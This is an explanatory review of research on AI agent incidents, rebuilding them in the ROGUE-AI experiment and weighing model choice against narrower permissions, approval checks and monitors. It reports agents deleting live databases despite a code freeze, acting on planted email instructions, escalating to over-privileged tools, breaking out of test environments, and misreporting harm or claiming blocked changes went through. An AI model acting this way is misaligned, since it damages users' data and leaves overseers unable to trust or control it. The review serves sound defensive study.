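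The dispute is partly about responsibility, which is separate from causation. PocketOS could have stored its token more carefully, but only Railway could add a delay for every customer, and only Anthropic and Cursor could make the agent less likely to use credentials it happened to find. In the post, Crane puts off the question of how to divide responsibility between the model and the integration, but argues that written instructions to a model are only advice and that enforcement has to come from the systems the agent connects to. That is a good reason to restrict access, but it does not excuse an agent that ignores the advice.

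The companies' remedies are only weak evidence about the cause. Railway delayed deletions, Amazon required peer review and Replit separated its databases. These changes all concern access or recovery, but they were also the changes the companies could make quickly. Railway does not control the models its customers use, and no company can promise that an agent will never again ignore an instruction. Replit also tried to improve its agent's answers by giving it access to the documentation on recovery.

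A single deletion is also weak evidence of how often a model would make the same mistake. If Replit's agent ignored a freeze once in a thousand sessions, almost any model, including the same one, would probably have done better on a second attempt, but if it did so in half of all sessions, choosing a different model could have made a large difference. Lemkin's records aren't enough to tell which is true, but researchers can estimate the rate by rebuilding the incident in a laboratory and running it many times.

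## What happens when incidents are rerun with the hazard removed or the model changed?

Wang and colleagues reran 96 of the incidents in their catalogue in an experiment called ROGUE-AI. They rebuilt the incidents offline with invented data, put current models in the agent's place, and counted how often the harm happened again. Nearly every rebuild had a matched control, which was identical except that it lacked the hazard, the feature of the agent's surroundings that the incident report blamed. They concluded that whether an incident repeats depends mostly on the agent's surroundings and task, and hardly at all on its model. The experiment is the most direct evidence available on this point, but it supports a weaker conclusion than theirs.

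### How the rebuilds work

The catalogue's incidents fall into 38 classes, each combining a setting, such as coding or payments, with a root cause, such as acting on the wrong target. Wang and colleagues used a fixed rule to pick the one or two best-documented incidents in each class, then added others from the same classes, for a total of 108 rebuilds.

AI coding agents wrote the rebuilds, and a model from a different vendor reviewed them. The coding agents could use only facts from the report and its primary sources, and filled any gaps with neutral defaults. They were not supposed to add a rule, a deadline or a hint that the report lacked, because any of these could change the tested agent's decision.

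Five models then worked through the rebuilds: two from OpenAI (GPT-5.6-luna and GPT-5.6-sol) and one each from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.6), Google (Gemini 3.5 Flash) and the Chinese company DeepSeek (DeepSeek-V4-Flash). Each model had three sessions in every condition. After each session, a program checked the files, database rows, payments and sent messages for harm. It did not use the agents' own accounts, which could be unreliable. Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of its 136 harmful sessions.

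In the rebuild of the Replit deletion, the agent receives a code repository and instructions that declare a code freeze. A user reports that the search for executives in a demo app is broken. According to a file in the repository, the tests use the same database as the live site and begin by recreating the table of executives. An agent that runs the tests to check its repair therefore wipes all 1,206 live records. The matched control is identical except that the tests create their tables in a temporary database, so any difference in harm must come from the shared database.

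The models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the shared database, and in none of the 15 control sessions. GPT-5.6-luna never wiped them in its six main sessions or in 60 later repeats, and GPT-5.6-sol never did in its three sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in one of three, so most of the deletions must have come from Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The shared database was necessary for the deletion, but using either GPT model would also have prevented it in these sessions.

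### Harm with and without the hazard

Across all the rebuilds, the share of sessions that ended in the reported harm ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6-luna to 33% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In the controls, which removed the hazard, it was at most 1%. GPT-5.6-luna, for example, caused harm in 64 of 357 sessions with the hazard and in 1 of 549 without it.

These averages combine rebuilds with very different results. All five models caused harm in 18 rebuilds, none did in 51, and some but not all did in the other 39. Wang and colleagues also repeated 15 of the rebuilds 30 times each with GPT-5.6-luna. It caused no harm in five of them, harm in at least 90% of sessions in seven, and harm at rates in between in the other three. This model therefore usually behaved consistently when the same situation was repeated.

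The paper's headline figure is that 89% of the rebuilds reproduced the reported harm. In the main runs, at least one of the five models caused harm in 57 rebuilds, or 53%. The 89% also includes another 39 rebuilds in which none of the five did. Older or weaker models caused the harm in 23 of these, and the other 16 reproduced it after changes such as giving the agent more turns or adding a product detail that the report had left out.

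### The 75%, the 18% and the 2%

Wang and colleagues compared the possible influences on harm rates by how much of the variance each explained. Variance measures how widely the rates are spread, as the average squared distance from their mean. Differences between rebuilds explained 75% of it, differences between root causes 18%, and differences between models 2%.

The paper does not explain how these shares were calculated, and they can be read in two ways. If the three are separate, only 5% is left for chance and for models reacting differently to the same hazard, which seems too little when the models split on 39 of 108 rebuilds. If the 18% is instead part of the 75%, because every rebuild belongs to a root cause, 23% is left. This second reading looks more likely, and it means the choice of model could matter more than the 2% suggests. A model that handles one hazard well and another badly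 may have an ordinary average, so most of its influence would be in the 23% and little of it in the 2%.

A factor that explains little of the variance overall can still have a large effect in particular cases. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that the scaffold, the software that runs the model, explained only 0.5% of the variance in safety results, but changing it moved one model's result on one test by as much as 47.5 percentage points.

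### Why the controls were almost free of harm

The design largely guaranteed the near-zero harm rate in the controls, so that rate is not strong evidence that the surroundings are to blame. Before testing any of the five models, Wang and colleagues ran a reckless script in each rebuild. The script had to cause harm when the hazard was present and none in the control. Almost any model will be safe in a control where a reckless script can do no damage.

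This is a good way to build a control, because it rules out harm that the task would have produced anyway. It does affect what the comparison can show. The experiment defines the effect of a hazard on a particular model as:

Effect = harm rate with the hazard − harm rate without it

The harm rate with the hazard removed is close to zero by construction, so the effect is just how often the model fails when it meets the hazard. It is about 18 percentage points for GPT-5.6-luna and 33 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This number measures both how dangerous the hazard is and how badly the model handles it. Keeping the hazard but using a model that never took the harmful step would also have cut the harm rate to zero, and that would not have shown that the surroundings were unimportant.

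Besides permissions, the rebuilds differ in their jobs, tools and requests, and some include an attacker or pressure to finish. In two of them, a malicious mail server copies every message, so sending any email causes harm. Others probably had a harm rate of zero because they lacked something that had led to the original mistake. For instance, Wang and colleagues never reproduced the Kiro deletion at Amazon in their cloud-operations rebuild, and they point out that reports of such cases describe little of the session before the harmful command. These factors add to the differences between rebuilds but provide very little evidence about access.

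### How the choice of models changes the result

A share of variance depends on which models and settings the researchers include. Each row of this invented example compares two models in two settings.

| Invented comparison | Harm rates in one setting | Harm rates in the other | Share due to settings | Share due to models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar models, very different settings | 10% and 14% | 50% and 54% | 99% | 1% |
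| Very different models, very different settings | 10% and 50% | 50% and 90% | 50% | 50% |
| Very different models, similar settings | 10% and 50% | 20% and 60% | 6% | 94% |

In the case with similar models and very different settings, the four rates average 32%. The settings average 12% and 52%, each 20 points from the overall mean, so they contribute 20², or 400. The models average 30% and 34%, each 2 points from the mean, so they contribute 2², or 4. The settings' share is 400 out of 404.

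Bringing in a much worse model reduces the settings' share to 50%, although the more dangerous setting still adds 40 points of harm. Making the settings more alike then raises the models' share to 94%, although the worse model still adds 40 points. The shares are correct, but they do not measure how much harm a company would prevent by changing its model or its settings.

Wang and colleagues compared fairly similar models in very different settings. All five models were in current use, and their overall harm rates were within 15 points of each other. The rebuilt incidents came from as many classes as possible, including mistaken payments, deleted photographs and agents that broke out of test environments. This variety is useful for checking many reports, but it makes it almost inevitable that the surroundings will account for a large share of the variation in harm.

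The experiment also included only incidents in which an agent had already caused harm or given way to an attack. If a careful model noticed a shared database and left it alone, there was no incident to rebuild. The experiment therefore leaves out many cases in which a good model prevented an incident, and it can't measure how often agents meet such hazards in ordinary work.

Other studies confirm that the split between model and harness (the software that runs a model and its tools) depends on which models are compared. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on 100 everyday tasks in up to five harnesses. The choice of model accounted for 95.7% of the variation in pass rates across all 12 models, but 65.6% among the five best. *MedicalHarness* (2026) compared models and harnesses on medical tasks in four test environments. The model mattered more in all four when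 five models were compared, but the harness mattered more in one of them when only three were.

Koc and colleagues attribute 75.5% of the variation in failures of a safety requirement to the model and 4.7% to the harness. This is compatible with the ROGUE-AI result, although the two look like opposites. Koc and colleagues averaged each result over the same 100 tasks before calculating the shares, which removed the differences between tasks that dominate the ROGUE-AI figures. Neither split measures the effect of changing the permissions while keeping the task the same.

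Tasks usually account for much of the variance in AI agents' test results. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) attributes about 33% of the variance in scores to task difficulty and another 26% to differences between benchmarks. So some rebuilt incidents would be much harder than others even if access made no difference.

### Where the model makes a difference

The model's influence varies greatly between types of hazard. The table shows harm rates with the hazard present for the six root causes with the most rebuilds. An untrusted component is a tool or package that was malicious or that changed after someone approved it.

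| Root cause | Rebuilds | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.6-luna | GPT-5.6-sol | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction | 43 | 0% | 7% | 9% | 28% | 22% |
| Unchecked authority | 19 | 29% | 32% | 43% | 43% | 44% |
| Untrusted component | 13 | 62% | 49% | 73% | 67% | 62% |
| Wrong target | 10 | 18% | 21% | 17% | 21% | 21% |
| Goal overreach | 9 | 27% | 21% | 28% | 27% | 45% |
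| Instruction disregard | 8 | 23% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 23% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused no harm in 138 sessions with untrusted instructions, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash caused harm in 28% of them. If a company's agent reads messages from strangers, changing the model could therefore prevent a lot of harm without any change to the agent's access. For wrong targets, the most common cause of real harm in the catalogue, all five models had harm rates between 17% and 21%. Each rate comes from only about 30 sessions, but the rates give no reason to think that switching among these models would have helped.

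Results from models outside the original five provide stronger evidence that the choice of model affects whether harm occurs. In 23 rebuilds, only older or weaker models reproduced the harm, while newer models avoided it with the hazard still in place. One of these incidents was a mistaken transfer of $441,000 in cryptocurrency, which the small model Llama-3.1-8B repeated. Wang and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they describe these as mistakes that current models no longer make, since a rebuild with no harm in 15 sessions could still have a true harm rate of up to about 20%.

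A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, caused harm in 12% of sessions on 63 of the rebuilds, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models on the same rebuilds. The gap between it and the best of the five could be due to chance, but the gap between it and the worst is too large for that. It also caused no harm in five rebuilds where at least four of the earlier models had. However, it was not tested on every rebuild, because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies in 30 and a setup error left out another 15. Agents running Claude Sonnet 5.5 had also written the rebuilds, which might have made the hazards easier for the same model to recognise.

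OpenAI has published larger improvements between models. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), resistance to instructions planted in outside content rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the share of successful attacks fell about 18-fold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the five models in the ROGUE-AI experiment. OpenAI was testing its own product and had trained the model against similar automated attacks, so the gain may be smaller against real attackers.

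Several benchmarks have also kept the task the same and changed only the model. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models 212 coding tasks that each contained a trap. It also included a harmless version of every task and counted a trap only if the agent had completed the harmless version in all four attempts, so that a model could not look safe just because it was too weak to do the work. Depending on the agent, the trap worked at least once in four attempts in 19% to 98% of tasks. In OpenAI's coding agent Codex, Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6-Sol were equally good at the harmless versions, but Qwen3.8-Max caused harm in 24% of the tasks and GPT-5.6-Sol in 64%.

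Li (2025), in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, reports a similarly wide range. In scenarios that pressured agents to meet a performance target, the 12 models' rates of breaking ethical, legal or safety rules ranged from 0% to 62.8%.

Even blocking every change leaves some harm that depends on the model. In *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026), Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues tested 19 models in simulated companies where software blocked every attempted change. Between 22% and 55% of the runs that produced an answer still contained a violation. The most common violation was a false claim, typically an agent telling a customer or colleague that a change had gone through after the system had refused it. Narrower permissions would not prevent these claims, and could create more occasions for them because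 the system would refuse more changes.

There is also good evidence that the product an agent runs in can matter more than the model. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often coding agents did more than the user had asked, such as deleting unrelated files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 1.1% of runs in OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, and in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code with its approval checks turned off. The largest gap between two models in the same product was 15.9 percentage points. Agents in OpenHands also completed slightly more of their tasks, so the caution apparently did little harm to performance. However, the products also differ in their instructions and tools, so the result does not isolate the effect of approval.

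### Which defences worked

About half of the ROGUE-AI rebuilds also ran with defences taken from the incident report or the vendor's later fix. Wang and colleagues adapted some of these tests to get round the defence, since a real attacker may know which defences a company uses.

There were four kinds of defence. The first gave the model extra instructions, labelled untrusted text, or had another model monitor its actions. The second, tool-layer checks, worked outside the model through lists of permitted actions, narrower credentials or spending limits. The third required a simulated user to confirm an action, and the fourth tracked where data had come from before it could be sent elsewhere. The harm figures below combine all five models.

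| Defence | Harmful sessions | Harmful sessions in adapted tests | Tasks completed by GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) | no figure |
| Tool-layer checks | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) | 57 of 120 (48%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | not tested | 7 of 27 (26%) |
| Data-flow tracking | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) | 18 of 27 (67%) |

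Instructions were the weakest protection, and their effectiveness depended heavily on the model. Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash accounted for 21 of the 26 harmful sessions, while GPT-5.6-luna had none. The other defences relied less on the model's judgement and left less harm. Their low counts may exaggerate the benefit, though, because 51 rebuilds had produced no harm with any of the five models even without a defence, so there was no observed harm in those rebuilds for a defence to prevent.

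Tool-layer checks did much worse in the adapted tests. Wang and colleagues attribute this mostly to checks that recognise a forbidden action by its form and so miss the same action in another form. A credential that cannot delete anything should not have this weakness. But the results combine narrower credentials with lists and filters, so the 28% is a poor guide to how well narrow permissions would hold up.

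One comparison isolates the effect of an integration decision. In a rebuilt incident, an MCP tool changed after the user had approved it. Harm occurred in 15 of 16 sessions when the approval was tied to the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it was tied to a digital fingerprint of the tool's description, which the software checked at every call.

Confirmation had a perfect record with a simulated user who approved only actions that the task had asked for and never got tired or distracted. Real users of one coding agent approved nearly every prompt, and users like them would let more of the harmful actions through.

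Confirmation also seems to have made GPT-5.6-luna less useful. It completed 7 of 27 tasks (26%) with confirmation, compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without any defence, perhaps because it stopped and waited or because the user refused a step the task needed. The other four models completed a larger share of their tasks with confirmation than without. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, completed 21 of 27 (78%), compared with 154 of 234 (66%). Each defence ran on a different set of rebuilds, so the tasks may have been easier or harder, and these figures can't establish how a defence affects task completion.

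### Warnings that name the hazard

Wang and colleagues also tested whether an agent would avoid the harm if it was told about the hazard. For each model, they chose 7 to 11 rebuilds in which that model had caused harm in at least two of its three sessions. They added a short note after every tool result and left the hazard and the agent's permissions unchanged. In the Replit rebuild, the note warned that the tests would drop the live database.

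Without a note, the models caused harm in 85% to 98% of these sessions. A note of the same length as the warning, but with no mention of the hazard, made almost no difference. When the note described the hazard but not its consequence, the models caused harm in 58% to 82% of sessions. When it described both, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in only 1 of 40 sessions. Harm also fell for the other four models, but the highest rate among them was still 62%.

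Restating the user's rule helped much less, leaving harm at 67% to 80%. Providing a safe way to do the task also often failed unless it was named in the task, in which case harm fell to between 17% and 60%. Many of these agents apparently did not connect a general rule with the action they were about to take. In 164 harmful sessions from two of the models, the agent never named the hazard in its own text before acting, although an earlier tool result had revealed it in 64 of those sessions.

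A deployer can add a warning to an agent's surroundings without changing the model, but the warning's value still depends on how well the model uses the information. A person or program must also recognise the hazard first. Someone who already knows that the tests will wipe the live database would do better to move the tests to another database. Warnings are more useful when the hazard has to stay, as with an agent that must be able to make payments.

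Some agents took harmful steps even when the danger was clearly visible. Wang and colleagues took 208 harmful sessions, returned each one to the moment before the first harmful step, and let the same model choose again with one thing changed. In 118 sessions, at least one change cut the harm by half or more. Most often, that change either removed the task's request for the harmful step or revealed a hazard the agent had not seen. But in 22 of 49 sessions with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 15 of 49 with Gemini 3.5 Flash, no change halved the harm, not even a warning immediately before the step. This happened in only 5 of the 110 sessions with the other three models. A company using either of these two models for such work would need to block the action or change the model, because warning the agent would often not be enough.

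## Do narrower permissions reduce harm, and what do they cost?

A company that wants to block harmful actions, not just warn its agents about them, can narrow an agent's access in three main ways. It can set a fixed ceiling for each role, so that any agent working for the finance department gets only that department's permissions. It can compute the permissions for each task from the user's request, so that an agent summarising a contract can read the contract but cannot send email. Or it can start every agent with very little access and let it request temporary elevation (extra access that expires after a set time).

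A role ceiling gives most tasks more access than they need. Task permissions can be much tighter, but before the work starts, a person or program has to predict what the task will need. Temporary elevation avoids this prediction, but somebody has to judge whether each request for more access is reasonable, often in the middle of a task.

### Permissions computed for each task

In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) compared role ceilings with task permissions on 600 invented office tasks from six departments of a fictional company. Each task is labelled with the minimum permissions it needs, from a list of 15 that includes reading a database and emailing outsiders. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. The model reads a task's description and gives each permission a confidence score.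 The system grants a permission if its score is above a threshold, which is higher for riskier permissions.

To measure exposure, Noyan gave three points to each of the four riskiest permissions, two points to each of the next eight, and one point to each of the remaining three. An agent with all 15 permissions therefore has an exposure of 31.

| Permissions granted | Exposure removed | Test tasks lacking a permission they needed |
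|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 0% | 0% |
| Role ceiling | 27.9% | 2% |
| Task classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Only what both allow | 84.4% | 23% |

Task permissions removed about three times as much exposure as role ceilings. Few companies would give every agent all 15 permissions, but the classifier also removed 78% of the exposure that remained under role ceilings.

The measure is flawed because it counts every removed permission as a gain, even when a task needs it. A system that granted nothing would score 100%. In the last row of the table, adding the ceiling to the classifier improved the score by 0.2 points, entirely by removing permissions that two tasks needed. Noyan's figures imply that a classifier that granted exactly what each task needed would have scored at most about 86%. The tested classifier is already close to that, so most of the room for improvement is in obstructing fewer tasks.

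Before the experiment, Noyan decided that such a system should be used to enforce permissions only if fewer than 10% of tasks lacked a permission they needed and precision (roughly the share of grants that are correct) was at least 90%. No version met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model given six examples, left only 11% of tasks without a permission they needed at the main setting, but it granted unneeded permissions in 42% of tasks, compared with 23% for the trained classifier. With only 100 test tasks, the classifier's true failure rate could be from about 14% to 30%.

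At 21%, a company whose agents do 10,000 tasks a year would have 2,100 that stalled or needed help. If an employee could fix each one in five minutes, that would take 175 hours a year, which is a small amount of work to protect a live database. The drawbacks would be far greater if the agents worked overnight, or if employees got tired of the interruptions and gave every agent full access.

Better classifiers may not help much, because some permissions are too coarse. "Read the database" covers both a public price list and confidential customer records, and no classifier can grant one without the other. This permission accounted for 34% of the unnecessary exposure that remained. Noyan replaced the classifier's judgement on external email with a fixed list of allowed cases, which reduced the share of obstructed tasks from 21% to 18% and improved precision.

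### Exposure removed and harm prevented

Noyan's tasks were all legitimate, and no agent carried out any of them. The 84.4% figure therefore measures permissions that an agent would not have had, not accidents or attacks that the system stopped.

How much harm task permissions prevent depends on which permissions agents misuse. Suppose a company's agents cause 100 harmful incidents a year, and in 60 of them the agent misuses a permission its task required, for example by paying the wrong supplier. Perfect task permissions could prevent at most the other 40. At a second company, where only 10 of 100 incidents involve misuse of a required permission, perfect task permissions could prevent up to 90. Exposure would fall by the same amount at both companies. Some of the wrong-target incidents in Wang and colleagues' catalogue probably involved required permissions.

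The exposure figure could also understate the benefit. An attacker who takes control of an agent will look for its most powerful permission, so removing one rarely needed permission might prevent a large share of the damage from attacks. But an attacker who can alter the task description can make the classifier grant too much access, as Noyan acknowledges. A classifier also controls only the credentials that the company deliberately hands over, so it would not have removed the token that the agent at PocketOS found in an unrelated file.

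### Progent: a rule for every call

Permissions set before a task starts cannot account for what the agent learns along the way. Surapani and colleagues argue that a system should instead authorise each action when the agent attempts it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule layer that does this from outside the model. It checks every tool call before it runs against a list of rules, which can specify both the tool and its inputs. For example, a rule might allow the agent to message only one colleague. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows and returns the reason to the agent so that it can try another way.

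In the main example, a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's email "TODOs for the week" says. A language model reads the request and writes the first set of rules, which allows only a search for that email. The email contains a request to post a summary of recent messages to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model then proposes letting the agent read recent email, look up the account and post to Slack. Once the agent has found the account name, the model proposes allowing messages only to that account.

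A separate program, called a solver, compares each proposed set of rules with the current one. If *A(P)* is the set of calls that the rules *P* allow, the new rules *P′* take effect automatically only when

*A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*

The new rules may allow only calls that the old rules already allowed. Restricting Slack messages to one account meets this condition, but adding the Slack tool does not, so adding it needs approval from a person or under a rule set in advance.

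One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. Even if both the agent and the model that writes the rules act on it, the solver classifies permission to send email as an expansion of the agent's permissions, so the agent cannot forward the inbox unless somebody approves the change. This guarantee rests on logic and holds whatever either model does, but it depends on the first set of rules and the approvals being sound.

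Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that uses planted instructions to try to hijack agents doing banking, travel and office tasks. They assumed a careless user who approved every expansion of the agent's permissions. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Model running the agent | Without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
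| Meta-SecAlign-70B (trained to resist such attacks) | 4.8% | 0.3% |

With GPT-4o, the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. On a second benchmark, ASB, Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

This is some of the best evidence that limiting access can do more than changing the model. Progent made attacks on GPT-4o about 40 times less likely to succeed, while switching to Claude Sonnet 4 made them about six times less likely. The benefits overlap, so adding Progent would have prevented 39 successful attacks per 100 attempts for a company using GPT-4o, but only six for one already using Claude Sonnet 4. All three models are now old, and newer ones resist planted instructions better, so the absolute gain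 today is probably smaller.

The result covers only attacks, whereas most of the real harm in Wang and colleagues' catalogue involved no attacker. Progent might also stop some accidents, but Shi and colleagues did not test this. They also left out two attacks that steered the agent towards a particular hotel, because the agent could carry these out with permissions it needed anyway. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that Progent does nothing about attacks on the text an agent produces, and that people easily make mistakes when writing its rules by hand.

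Attackers who knew about Progent and tried to manipulate the updates did only slightly better. This is encouraging, since checks outside the model did much worse in the adapted ROGUE-AI tests, but Shi and colleagues tried only three kinds of adapted attack. Progent also can check only the calls that pass through it. When users install it as a separate program between an existing agent and its tool servers, it cannot check tools built into the agent.

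### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson and colleagues propose a system for temporarily raising an agent's permissions, which they call elastic least privilege. An agent starts with a small baseline of permissions. Its owner also sets an envelope, which is the most access the agent can obtain without a policy change. The agent can request more access within the envelope, but each grant expires and uses up part of a budget while the agent holds it. The budget refills slowly, and if it runs out, the agent returns to its baseline.

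The price of extra access depends on what the agent holds and on how often it has asked:

Cost per minute = *s* × the sum of (*h* × *w*) over all extra permissions

Here *w* is the power of a permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises with repeated requests, and *s* rises as the session gets closer to a combination of abilities that the organisation forbids.

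In an illustration with a budget of 600 units, a developer asks the agent to repair a failing build. The agent first gets permission to read the code, which uses 1.5 units a minute. Six minutes later it adds permission to write, which raises the total to 14 units a minute, and after another six minutes it gives up both permissions. The repair uses 93 units. Taking both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240 units, and the agent would have held write access for more than three times as long.

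In a second illustration, a planted instruction makes the agent request access to one private repository after another. Each request uses more of the budget than the last, and the budget runs out after the agent has gained access to eight of the 48. The owner receives a single request covering 22 more, which looks odd for an agent that is supposed to summarise issues. But the budget does not protect the first eight, since an agent can copy their contents in seconds. A fixed prohibition that no budget can override stops the agent from publishing them.

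Nobody has yet built or tested the full system. Parkinson and colleagues chose the numbers in their simulation to make the system's behaviour visible, and say that the simulation is not an empirical result. The proposal also assumes that every credential passes through the program that issues them, so an agent could use a forgotten token without spending any of its budget. An attacker could also disrupt legitimate work by draining the budget. And the pricing is useful only if agents respond to it by choosing less powerful tools, and their behaviour when given a choice makes that far from certain.

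### What agents do with spare privilege

People mostly leave their excess permissions unused, but many AI agents use theirs. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario gave the agent six tools that could complete the task, three of which had more privilege than necessary. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. The ordinary tools do this through the HR system, with its usual checks and records, while one of the more powerful tools writes directly to the database. To see how agents react to setbacks, Yang and colleagues made the ordinary tools return temporary errors.

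Six of the 11 models used an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of scenarios before they had tried all the ordinary ones. The rate was 64.9% for the small model Qwen3-8B, but below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Some models used over-privileged tools mostly after errors. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in only five scenarios, but did so in another 13 after trying one ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two.

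The models had identical tools, so the differences in their results come from the models themselves. General safety training did not reliably help. After one such method, a Qwen model was much more likely to refuse harmful requests, but its use of over-privileged tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training that specifically targeted least privilege worked better, reducing the rate for Qwen3-8B to 27.0% with little loss of general ability.

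A deployer could have brought every model's rate to zero by removing the three powerful tools. This would have had no downside in these scenarios, because the ordinary tools were always sufficient, but in practice a deployer often does not know in advance whether they will be. A more powerful tool also makes a mistake more dangerous, but Yang and colleagues measured only which tool the agent called, not any resulting damage.

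The pricing in elastic least privilege depends on agents noticing how powerful their tools are. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of telling them, by adding a short label such as "administer, cost 9/10" to each tool's description. They ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models in October 2026, and the agents were free to ignore the labels.

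The labels reduced premature use of over-privileged tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. Labels in the same format that gave only the tool's response time did not reduce it for any model, so the information about privilege must have caused the reduction. But most of the improvement was a delay, as agents typically tried each ordinary tool once, got an error from each, and then used a powerful tool anyway. The original benchmark does not count this later use as over-privileged, although in this test an ordinary tool always worked on the second attempt.

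The labels worked better when the agents were also told to use the least privilege necessary and to retry before escalating. The table shows results for the five larger models with neither the labels nor this instruction, and with both.

| Model | Used an over-privileged tool at any point | Completed the task without one |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% → 57.0% | 5.5% → 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% → 39.3% | 18.8% → 51.1% |
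| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% → 51.3% | 3.9% → 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% → 2.4% | 50.9% → 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% → 3.3% | 11.9% → 20.0% |

Even with both additions, three of these models used excess privilege in at least 39% of scenarios. That is too often for a deployer to rely on labels where a powerful tool could do serious damage. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely escalated, but in most scenarios it tried each ordinary tool once, reported the errors and stopped without finishing the task. The instruction alone raised its safe completions to 30.0%, more than the combination did.

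### Approval fatigue

Many systems for extending an agent's access eventually ask a person for approval. Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, according to Resilient Cyber, which attributes the figure to Anthropic's own data. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives a more recent figure of 97%.

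Anthropic also tested whether people notice dangerous requests. Hyrax reports that testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Even early in a session, testers missed more than four in five, so fatigue can't be the main reason for the misses, though it could account for the decline. Many people may be unable to tell from a line of code what it will do.

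Users are much more willing to reject a plan than a single command. According to Hyrax, they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. Some of these rejections must be about design rather than danger, but they suggest that people give plans more thought. A company that wants real human review might therefore do better to ask for it once, before the work begins, and again only for the few steps that can't be undone.

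Anthropic's solution is an automatic classifier that reviews the commands. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and its performance did not decline during a session. Anthropic benefits commercially when its agent can work longer without interruption, and the 89% does not measure how many safe commands the classifier also blocked. The classifier also leaves the agent's permissions as wide as before and relies on a second model to catch the agent's mistakes. The 116 dangerous commands it missed would have run with whatever access the agent had.

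Narrower permissions can reduce the number of approval prompts, which may make each one more useful. Anthropic says a sandbox is safe but takes work to maintain, because somebody has to configure each new capability. In Shi and colleagues' tests, only 6% of Progent's rule changes needed approval. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion, but Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness who would never allow unrestricted payments. More reassuringly, Progent held the attack success rate to 1.0% even when the simulated user approved everything.

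### Teleport's comparison of incident rates

All of this evidence comes from simulations and benchmarks. *The 2026 Infrastructure Identity Survey* (2026) by Teleport, which sells software for controlling access to computer systems, appears to offer evidence from real organisations. It draws on telephone interviews with 205 security and infrastructure leaders in December 2025. Among organisations whose AI systems had more access than they needed, 76% reported an incident, compared with 17% of those that limited access to what the task required.

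Teleport (2026) said in a press release that over-privileged systems "drive" the higher rate. In the company blog post *2026 Research*, Pitts (2026) writes that least privilege can reduce incidents by up to 4.5 times. The survey does not justify either claim.

Teleport did not publish the sizes of the two groups, but its other figures allow an estimate. For 59% of all organisations to have reported an incident, about 71% must have been in the over-privileged group. The 17% would then be about ten of some 59 organisations. The gap is still far too large to be due to chance. But 71% is close to the 70% who said that their AI systems had more access than a person in the same job would get, so Teleport may have used that answer to form the groups. If it did, it was not measuring whether the access exceeded what the task needed. Teleport also defined incidents loosely, counting the 24% of organisations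 that only suspected one along with the 35% that had a confirmed one.

A bigger problem is that organisations with over-privileged AI probably differ in other ways, above all in how much they use AI. Suppose 100 companies use AI heavily and 80% of them have an incident, while 100 use it lightly and 20% do. Suppose also that access makes no difference, but 90 of the heavy users and ten of the light users grant AI too much access. The over-privileged group would then have an incident rate of 74% and the other group 26%, which would look like an effect of access even though heavy use caused the whole difference.

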